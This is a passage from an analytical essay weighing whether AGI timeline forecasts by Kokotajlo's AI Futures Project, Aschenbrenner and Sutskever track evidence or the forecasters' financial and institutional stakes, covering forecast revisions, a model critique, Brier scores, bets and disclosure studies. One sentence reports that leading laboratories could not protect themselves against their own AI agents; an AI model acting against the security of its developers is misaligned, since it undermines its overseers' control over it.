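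Once he has bought, he can sell for a profit of $20 a share as soon as other investors come round to his 30% estimate, even if demand never explodes. This gives him an incentive to say that AI will be enormous and that the market hasn't noticed yet. A manager who had bet against AI would have the opposite incentive. Aschenbrenner published his essay months before his fund's first investors put in money, when persuading the market could have raised the price of shares he wanted to buy. But the essay also attracted those investors, which was probably worth more to him than lower share prices.

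A fund can profit without AGI, so its manager's stake doesn't push him towards forecasting AGI in any particular year. But his confidence in AI spending could make him more confident about AGI, because he uses one to argue for the other.

An early, alarming date helps the director of a forecasting nonprofit attract journalists and donors, as the Rolodex hypothesis would suggest. But if the date is too early, officials won't prepare, because they would have no time to influence what happens. He also has more to lose from a bad forecast than most founders do, because his organisation exists to forecast. When a date gets close and nothing has happened, he has a reason to postpone it before it embarrasses him. Staff and donors who joined because they share his view probably bias him further by making his forecast the normal one in the office.

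Of the three, Kokotajlo's nonprofit has the clearest incentive to favour short timelines, but his belief in them is also the best documented from before he had an organisation to fund. His work may have made him slower to abandon that belief, but it can't have caused it.

### How far do these studies apply to AGI?

None of this research is about AI forecasts. Share analysts find out within months whether they were right, and the people at the racetrack found out within minutes. Someone who forecasts AGI in 2032 can go years without a clear correction, which gives exaggeration and wishful thinking more time to grow. The experiments also assigned people roles in disputes they had no views about, whereas a founder starts with strong views and knows the subject well. His expertise might protect him, but it would also help him find arguments for what he wants to believe.

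A stake can make forecasts better too. The accurate analysts in Hong and Kubik's data did get better jobs, though optimistic analysts also did. The industrial economists who needed good forecasts for their own companies stayed closest to the consensus, which was hard to beat. Aschenbrenner's fund could afford to hire a director of research, and Kokotajlo's donors pay for people to work on forecasts full time, which few hobbyists could do. Fund managers also lose money when they are wrong, unlike professors with the same opinion.

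The balance of these effects probably depends on how quickly the forecaster finds out he was wrong and whether being wrong hurts him. Aschenbrenner can check every day whether he was right about memory prices, but not whether he was right about AGI. Even a reader who knows which way a founder's incentives push doesn't know how much to correct for them. If a founder predicts AGI in 2029, the reader can't tell from these studies whether he would have said 2029 or 2033 without a company.

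## Did the forecasts follow the evidence or the founders' interests?

Kokotajlo has changed his forecast several times, so an outsider can check what prompted each change and whether it helped his nonprofit. He does fairly well on this test. In 2025 he moved his dates later while the nonprofit was raising money after *AI 2027* came out, and in 2026 he moved them earlier when AI progress sped up. This still doesn't show what he would have predicted without the nonprofit. Sutskever has given one wide range in public and Aschenbrenner has hardly changed his forecast since 2024, so there is much less to check for either of them.

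The most useful changes to a forecast are those that would hurt the forecaster's own interests if others believed them, because people rarely have a reason to invent these. A change that suits the forecaster may be just as honest, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project published a history of Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, which Lifland had compiled from old posts and surveys. The table combines that history with the group's later updates. AGI here means TED-AI, the group's strict definition. The April 2026 figures are calculated from the group's statement that both medians had shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

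| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

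In November 2026 the group's authors gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their median forecasts must now be fairly close to the end of 2027.

Kokotajlo's forecast changed most in 2020, long before he had an organisation to fund. His estimates imply a median of about 2050 early that year and 2030 by November, although the second figure was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

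The group also forecasts two earlier milestones. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Event | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
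|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's August forecast was for a harder milestone than his April forecast, so the change in date doesn't mean he had become more cautious.

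Since August the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Before that, the authors hadn't agreed on whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies now slow AI down, AGI could arrive years after these dates without showing the forecasts were wrong.

### Later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out. He credited an analysis by Lifland and Jurkovic, but added that the recent slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, had probably shaped his intuitions. The scenario kept its title. The LessWrong post *Comments on AI 2027* called this odd because, if the authors' own medians were right, the scenario would be proved wrong just before its warning was needed.

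In July Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033. One reason was a trial by METR in which open-source programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. In August Kokotajlo gave a median of about the end of 2029, and by November he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

These changes look like statements against interest. Only weeks before the group announced its $4.49 million in funding in September 2025, Kokotajlo told the public that AGI was further away than he had forecast, though he could have waited until after the announcement. The changes also led to newspaper stories about an expert pushing back his predicted date for the end of humanity, which was probably unpleasant for a professional forecaster.

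Pushing back the forecast probably did Kokotajlo little harm, since a delay of a few years doesn't threaten the nonprofit much, and moving a date that is about to look wrong protects a forecaster's reputation. But 2027 was still more than a year away in August 2025, so he wasn't yet under much pressure to abandon that date.

Lifland's forecasts are also evidence that the nonprofit's interests don't determine its dates. He and Kokotajlo share an employer, donors and most of their data, yet their medians differed by three years in April 2025 and four in January 2026. If they had chosen the date best for fundraising, they would probably have chosen the same one.

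### A critique of the timeline model

Another reason Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 was that he had corrected errors in the group's model. In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal had published a long critique of the model. His main objection was that the group hadn't justified its assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon might take less time than the one before.

That assumption strongly affects the forecast. Suppose the time horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 45 months, however many there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years. The starting horizon makes little difference, as the table shows for a target of 2,000 hours, about one working year.

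| Time horizon at the start | Months to reach 2,000 hours if doublings speed up | Months if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 34 | 58 |
| 15 seconds | 39 | 85 |

Under this forecasting model, if today's AI could handle only 15-second tasks, it would reach year-long tasks just five months later than if it could handle 15-minute tasks. The forecast therefore depends little on how capable AI is today, which is supposed to be its main evidence.

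Lifland and his co-authors accepted several of titotal's points. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media didn't represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They dropped one of their arguments for accelerating doublings, which relied on companies having better models internally than they release. They also agreed that their forecasts for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, fitted badly with their time horizon forecasts. But they defended their guess at the highest possible RE-Bench score, saying it was better than fitting no curve.

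The forecasters kept accelerating doublings, and the date still depended heavily on them in the revised model of December 2025. When one reader turned the acceleration off, the Automated Coder didn't arrive until 2042. The nonprofit's finances don't explain this problem, since forecasters with no stake could have made the same assumption. A critic with no special access found it by reading their published work.

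### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions early in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. The group judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
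| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The authors would have given themselves a better grade if they had counted each of the 15 predictions equally, with an average of 75% and a median of 84%. They instead made the defensible choice to average by category, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they consider less informative than AI's abilities.

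The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on which trajectory one treats as the prediction. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace in the graph the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the overall pace at about 75% of the scenario's, within a range of 70% to 90%. They also admitted some misses in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened, and the public is much more concerned about AI than a survey found. Security at the leading laboratories was also weaker than in the scenario, because the laboratories couldn't protect themselves against their own AI agents.

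The revenue forecast in *AI 2027* now looks too low. In the scenario, the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to the newsletter writer Zvi, or about $67 billion a year. Valuations are still behind the scenario, in which the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026, $1 trillion more than Anthropic's valuation when it was about to go public.

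None of this shows when AGI will arrive, because a forecaster can be right about revenue and wrong about how much further AI has to go. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people also disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, so two forecasters can expect the same scores and have very different timelines. But the group does check its forecasts and report errors in both directions.

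### Earlier dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR revised its measurements and tested newer models, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of the change in his forecast came from his impression of a single model, the kind of evidence that hopes and fears can most easily affect.

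In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If current uplift is only 1.2, which is consistent with the METR study he cites, the date moves to about May 2029.

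Kokotajlo said he was struck that this method, a similar one based on revenue, and the older one based on time horizons all gave nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, which makes their agreement less reassuring. In a footnote that few forecasters would have included, the AI Futures Project conceded that its authors might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his inputs for the full one.

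Much of the evidence also came from people with their own stakes. Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though the authors thought the staff probably overestimated it. In April the authors had given some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research sooner than the authors did. So other people's interests might affect Kokotajlo's forecast even if his own don't.

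In the comments on the August update, a reader worried that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were no closer together than before, even though Kokotajlo's was now less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning", but three months later the gap between their medians had almost disappeared.

### The November report from inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (One way to get this is 2 to the power of 0.8. METR's range would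 then give anything from about 1.2 to 2.4.)

Five days after METR's report, they said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They wrote that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and called for an industry-wide pause.

In August the group estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace. That figure averaged many measures, including AI's effect on the speed of research, which was far behind most of the others. The five-month lead claimed in November is for that effect alone, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The effect went from well behind the scenario to ahead of it in three months, mostly because METR had published a new estimate.

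Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the group's, had given an acceleration of this size less than a 4% chance by November. Either the model or METR's estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting this result if it was true and a 10% chance of reporting it by mistake. Someone who started at 4% should then raise their probability to only 25%. To get above 50%, they would have to think the chance of such a mistake was below about 3%, or that the original 4% had been too low. The group mostly decided that the 4% had been too low and began looking for faults in the model. They may be right, since the model had known weaknesses, but people also react this way when a vivid new result persuades them.

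Outsiders can't check the most important data because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also needs Anthropic's permission to work there. The report's measure of progress relies on well-specified tests, which may exaggerate how much AI helps with ordinary, messier research.

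This is the main point of a rival analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google work with AI. Naam found that between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable detail. AI might be speeding up one company more than another, or the two kinds of measurement might give conflicting results no matter which company they were applied to.

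Lifland and colleagues didn't rely on a single calculation. The table gives some of their other estimates for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
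| Run the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods draw on information from Anthropic or on METR's report about it. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, several of these dates are wrong for the same reason.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agreed that timelines should shorten but thought many people were correcting for not having listened earlier to what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their progress. Other prominent researchers, including Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, became more alarmed in the same weeks, so the nonprofit's incentives can't be the whole explanation. The researchers could still have influenced one another, since many know each other well and they were reacting to the same report.

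The November change suited the AI Futures Project better than any before it. Forecasting an intelligence explosion the following year attracts journalists, and the group had budgeted its 2025 donations to last until the end of 2026, so it was presumably raising money again. But by January 2028 everyone will know whether the forecast was right, and the group will look foolish if it has been wrong about 2027 twice.

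### Sutskever's five to twenty years

Sutskever gave his only public range in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Asked when AI would learn as well as a person and then become superhuman, he said about five to twenty years, or between 2030 and 2045. He also repeated that the field needed new research, not just bigger models.

Sutskever's investors can't have liked the later end of that range, since a fifteen-year wait is hard to justify at the price they paid. Five years is much more attractive, but he didn't say which end he thought more likely. The range also protects him, because nobody can call it wrong before 2046.

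His view of scaling is more convenient, because it gives investors a reason to fund a small laboratory. But the view may also be why he founded the company, and researchers without his stake share it.

He had also begun to doubt the plan to release nothing until the company had a superintelligence, because timelines might be long and because people should see powerful AI working in the world before it becomes overwhelming. The first reason is close to a statement against interest, since he was admitting that the original plan might take too long. But investors would probably welcome a company that was more willing to sell something.

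The interview may not have marked a change of forecast. Gross had suggested in 2024 that a product was a few years off, but Sutskever had said only that superintelligence was "within reach". When Nvidia invested in July 2026, Sutskever said his research was worth scaling up, which is encouraging for investors but gives no new date. He has given only one range, so outsiders have nothing to compare it to and can't tell whether his forecasts follow the evidence.

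### Aschenbrenner's essay, two years later

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay contains enough dated predictions to score, and most of them have held up well.

He expected the world to be investing around $500 billion a year in AI by 2026. In November, Hindustan Times wrote that he had "more or less predicted" the industrial transformation now under way. The newspaper was judging the direction of his forecast, not his dollar figure, but most investors doubted that direction in 2024.

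He thought the largest training cluster of 2026 would need about one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia's agreement with Murati's Thinking Machines alone covers at least that much, and the company is far from the biggest in AI. Signing an agreement is not the same as finishing a data centre, but his estimate no longer sounds extravagant.

He was a little early on revenue. He guessed that a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. In November, revenue at Anthropic, which he didn't have in mind, was running at about $80 billion a year, up from an average of $67 billion in the third quarter. At that pace it would reach $100 billion within months.

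The essay was less accurate about the growth of individual training runs. Aschenbrenner's extrapolation required the computing power used to train the best models to grow about threefold a year, but as of early 2026 the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The group was very unsure, because companies keep such details secret. AI kept improving anyway, partly through what Aschenbrenner had called unhobbling. Coding agents became a large business, with Anthropic's Claude Code reaching $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

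The capability forecasts are the hardest to score. Aschenbrenner predicted that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They do on most exams and in mathematics, but based on Naam's data, they still seem to struggle with long, messy projects that a good graduate could finish. The essay's central claim, that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, can't be scored for another year.

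He therefore correctly predicted much of what his fund depended on, but less of what AGI requires. Someone who expected AI to become a huge industry without reaching AGI this decade could have predicted the same spending, power and revenue.

### The November 2026 letter

Aschenbrenner told investors in November to expect "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026). Mint reports that he also expects Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027 and AI to make three years' worth of progress during 2027.

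These dates are almost the same as those in his 2024 essay, where he forecast AGI by 2027 and superintelligence perhaps a year later. His fund has since gained more than 1,500%, then lost two-thirds of its value, and neither seems to have changed his timeline. AI has stayed fairly close to his predictions, so he may not have had much reason to change it, though a skeptic could call this stubbornness. The main difference is that he sounds more certain. In 2024 he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and he now presents his dates as what will happen, barring a regulatory ban.

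Reports of his revenue forecast differ. Hindustan Times reports that he expects Anthropic alone to reach an annualised rate of $1.2 trillion at the end of 2027. Mint reports that he expects Anthropic and OpenAI together to earn more than $1 trillion during the year. If Anthropic grew steadily to the first figure, it would earn about $410 billion in 2027, and OpenAI would have to earn about $590 billion for Mint's figure to be right. He thinks Anthropic is winning, so he seems unlikely to have forecast this, and Mint may have mistaken a year-end rate for the full-year total. Either way, he expects laboratories to be earning at a rate above $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

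Almost everything in the letter serves his interests. Anthropic is one of the fund's largest holdings, and investors who had just lost most of their money in a month needed a reason to stay. He even argued that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade", so in his account neither rapid progress nor government restrictions should worry investors much.

Two things count in his favour. The fund isn't accepting new money for now, so he wasn't using the letter for immediate fundraising. He also made forecasts that anyone can check within about a year, and wrote that either the fund or the market would then have "an extraordinary amount of egg on the face".

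Gavin Baker of Atreides warned that the thesis depends on the leading laboratories keeping their advantage over competitors. His firm has invested in one of those competitors, Safe Superintelligence, so his criticism also serves his interests, though he may well be right.

### Which changes went against the speaker's interest?

| Change or statement | Main evidence behind it | Effect on the venture |
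|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, later dates in 2025 | Slower progress than the scenario, errors in the model, METR's trial | Mostly harmful |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, earlier dates in April and August 2026 | METR's time horizons, staff reports, impressive models | Mildly helpful |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2027 again in November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | Helpful now, risky by 2028 |
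| Sutskever, five to twenty years | His view that AI needs new research | Mixed |
| Aschenbrenner, superintelligence in 2028 | Little change since 2024 | Helpful |

In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later, which makes his move to earlier dates in 2026 more believable. Someone who reported only convenient evidence would probably have stayed at 2027 or 2028 and avoided the headlines about postponing doom. This is evidence that he changes his mind honestly, but it doesn't show that he changes it by the right amount. His median moved from December 2030 to around the end of 2027 in under a year, and forecasters in other fields tend to revise too much.

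Three people can't show whether founders in general follow the evidence. Even if founders' interests had no effect and each forecast was equally likely to move in a convenient or an inconvenient direction, all three would move in the convenient direction one time in eight. There are also fewer than three usable cases, because only Kokotajlo has revised a dated public forecast more than once. It is also hard to tell which direction served a founder's interests. When Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back in 2025, the change hurt his fundraising but protected his reputation, so a determined critic could have found a selfish motive whichever way he moved it.

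The evidence and the founders' interests have also both favored shorter timelines for most of 2026. AI has advanced quickly, so a founder who shortened his timeline could have been following either. If progress stalled in 2027, Aschenbrenner would have to tell investors that superintelligence was further away while his fund still held a stake in Anthropic, and Kokotajlo would have to postpone the same date a second time.

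## What would make a founder's forecast easier to trust?

A founder could give probabilities for events and let somebody else judge whether they happened, bet on his forecasts, disclose what he stands to gain, or leave the forecasting to people with no stake. Scored forecasts look the most useful, although scores on nearer events can't show when AGI will arrive. Disclosure is easy to arrange, but it made advice worse in some experiments. Kokotajlo's group has tried all four to some extent, while Sutskever and Aschenbrenner have done much less.

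### Scored forecasts

The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability forecast. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, someone who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.7² = 0.49, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.3² = 0.09. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

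Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score. That score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose a founder privately gives AGI by 2027 a 30% chance. If he says 30%, he expects to score 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If he says 70%, he expects 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.37.

That only matters if he cares about his score. Suppose a donor paid him a bonus of $10,000 × (1 − score). He would earn $7,900 on average by forecasting honestly and $6,300 by exaggerating. He might happily give up the $1,600 difference if an alarming forecast brought in another million dollars of donations.

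Scoring also requires the forecaster to specify the event, the date and who will judge the outcome in advance. Phrases like "within reach", which gives no date, and "strikingly plausible", which gives no probability, can't be scored. A median date alone isn't much use, because it gives the event a 50% chance by that date, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Forecasters need to give probabilities for several dates.

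Around the start of 2024, Kokotajlo updated an earlier list of his probabilities for AGI arriving in each year. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they gave AGI a 39% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2027. AGI hasn't arrived as of December 2026, so he is about to get a Brier score of 0.15 on the 2026 forecast, where lower is better. A sceptic who said 5% would score 0.0025. This counts against Kokotajlo a little, since the sceptic's forecast made AGI's absence about 1.6 times as probable as his did.

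A useful track record has to come from forecasts that can be checked sooner. In a survey by the AI Digest, which Epoch AI later helped to analyse, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecasts for two benchmarks were almost exactly right. On one of these, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, expecting 62% when the result was 82%.

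Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts score 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of about 0.26. Guessing 50% each time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category, a risk whenever a forecast depends on a company's own ratings.

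Even a long record of good forecasting scores may be weak evidence that someone's AGI forecast is right. Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and they did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, and he and Lifland disagree partly about how to interpret benchmark scores.

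A good record should make readers trust a founder's forecast of next year's revenue or benchmark scores more than his date for AGI. The AI Futures Project invited another round of forecasts in January 2026. Its published grades for *AI 2027* are also useful, but Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work.

### Bets with written terms

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error in *AI 2027*, at least $250 to anyone who changed its authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It also asked people who disagreed to bet. Within a few weeks it had received many offers and confirmed two.

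In one bet, Diego Basch wagered that AI wouldn't reach the group's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Each side put up $100, and Guillermo Rauch will judge. Lifland's median forecast for that milestone was 2030, so he should have expected his side to lose.

The other bet, with the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, is about whether *AI 2027* will look as accurate in April 2028 as *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The group wins $800 if it does and pays $100 if it doesn't, so it needs an 11% chance of winning to break even. The colleague who announced the bet complained that "we're basically giving money away to Jan". He may have been joking, but the remark implies that he thought the group's chance was below 11%.

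The group soon noticed that most of the bets it was offered depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Twenty bets on that question would test its forecasting hardly better than one, so it asked for bets on other questions, such as what would happen if one occurred.

Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI researcher, made a larger bet in December 2024 with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

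At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser mainly gives up the choice of charity. They have already had to clarify the obituary-writing task and soften the mathematics one, and a panel of judges will have broad discretion over the rest.

The best-drafted of these bets is on economic growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. The terms specify the official data series, exclude AI systems from the population, and measure growth from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If the government's first estimate is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two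 sides wait for its third. However, the two sides didn't name an arbiter or put money in escrow.

| Bet | Side expecting faster progress risks | It could win | Chance it needs to break even | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project against Basch | $100 | $100 | 50% | End of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project against Kulveit | $100 | $800 | 11% | April 2028 |
| Brundage against Marcus | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | End of 2027 |
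| MacAskill and two others against Moll and Ho | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | End of 2033 |

None of these bets has a winner yet. Aschenbrenner's fund had far more money at risk than all of them together, but it never specified an event that a judge could rule on. Safe Superintelligence has published no claim with a date that someone could bet against.

### When the sceptic pays first

The break-even chances in the table assume that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins, which may not be true. If the economy grows 15% in a year, MacAskill's side will probably be much richer anyway and have less use for the winnings. If a dollar is worth only half as much to them then, they need a 33% chance of winning to break even, not 20%. The payments are indexed to inflation, but that doesn't solve this problem.

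The usual fix is for the sceptic to pay first, while the forecaster can still use the money. Suppose the sceptic pays X now, the forecaster repays Y after t years if there is no AGI, and he could otherwise earn a return of r a year. The bet is worth taking if his probability of AGI is above

1 − X(1 + r)^t / Y.

Kokotajlo once accepted $1,000 in a bet that requires him to repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if an arbiter isn't convinced in 2030 that AGI exists. If he invested the $1,000 for seven years at 5% above inflation, he would have about $1,400, so he could come out ahead even if he lost. Someone certain that AGI was impossible could have taken the same bet, so it isn't evidence of Kokotajlo's timeline. With the same return, he would have had to promise about $2,800 to show that he thought AGI by 2030 was more likely than not.

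Greg Colbourn accepted much harsher terms in 2024, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation. Assuming a 5% return, the bet is worthwhile for Colbourn only if he puts the chance of extinction by then above roughly 40%. His median date for human extinction was shortly after January 2028.

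Commenters objected that Colbourn could have borrowed the money. Repaying double after about three and a half years amounts to interest of roughly 21% a year above inflation, and extinction would also cancel a loan at a lower rate. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that he mainly wanted to show he was serious.

Kokotajlo made the same objection when someone offered him a €10,000 bet. He already had cheaper ways to act on his beliefs, such as paying off student loans slowly and buying a car on credit. He recalled making several bets on AGI, worth about $1,000 in total, but said they weren't rational and that he made them "to prove my seriousness".

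Sceptics also risk not being repaid. If the forecaster locks up enough money to guarantee repayment, he can't spend it, which defeats the purpose of paying him first. Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. Grilo went ahead because he expected to get 90% of the repayment and needed only about 60% for the bet to be worthwhile.

### What disclosure does to advice

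American regulators have tried to make stock analysts more trustworthy since the scandals of the late 1990s, when analysts recommended their banks' clients too generously. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted *Regulation Analyst Certification*, which requires an analyst to certify in each research report that it accurately reflects his personal views, and to disclose whether any of his pay relates to those views.

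An analyst who signs that certificate is promising that he believes what he wrote. One who has talked himself into admiring a client can sign it honestly, and so could a founder who has come to believe his own pitch. Regulators also don't often use the rule to punish anyone. When the SEC brought a case about 13 years after adopting it, a Compliance Week writer who had never covered the rule before could find almost nothing about earlier cases.

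FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, goes further. Its Rule 2241, as summarised in *Research Analyst Rules*, makes firms keep investment bankers out of analysts' supervision, budgets and pay. Firms can't promise a client favourable research, and analysts can't help win a client's business. Firms must also disclose material conflicts, which according to JD Supra include owning 1% or more of a class of ordinary shares in the company being researched.

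Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241* reports that the SEC has since released 12 firms from promises they made in a settlement over biased research, partly because Rule 2241 now exists. Regulators evidently didn't think disclosure was enough, since they also banned the worst conflicts. They changed analysts' pay, supervision and disclosures within a few years, so it would be hard to credit disclosure alone for any later improvement in the advice.

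*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) isolated the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest in a laboratory experiment. Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar, with advice from people who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Those paid for high guesses exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the conflict, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough.

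An invented example shows how disclosing a founder's stake could leave readers worse off. A founder thinks AGI will arrive in 2032. If readers don't know about his stake, he says 2030 and they believe him, so their estimate is two years earlier than his real one. If he discloses it, he says 2028 and they add only one year, so their estimate is 2029, three years too early.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more. Advisers may expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel that a warning makes exaggeration more acceptable. A later paper by the same researchers, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examined both mechanisms in further studies.

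Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, and real advisers may also worry about their reputation or punishment. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Founders who are sincere about their forecasts don't look like liars, so readers may well discount those forecasts too little.

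### What the ventures disclose

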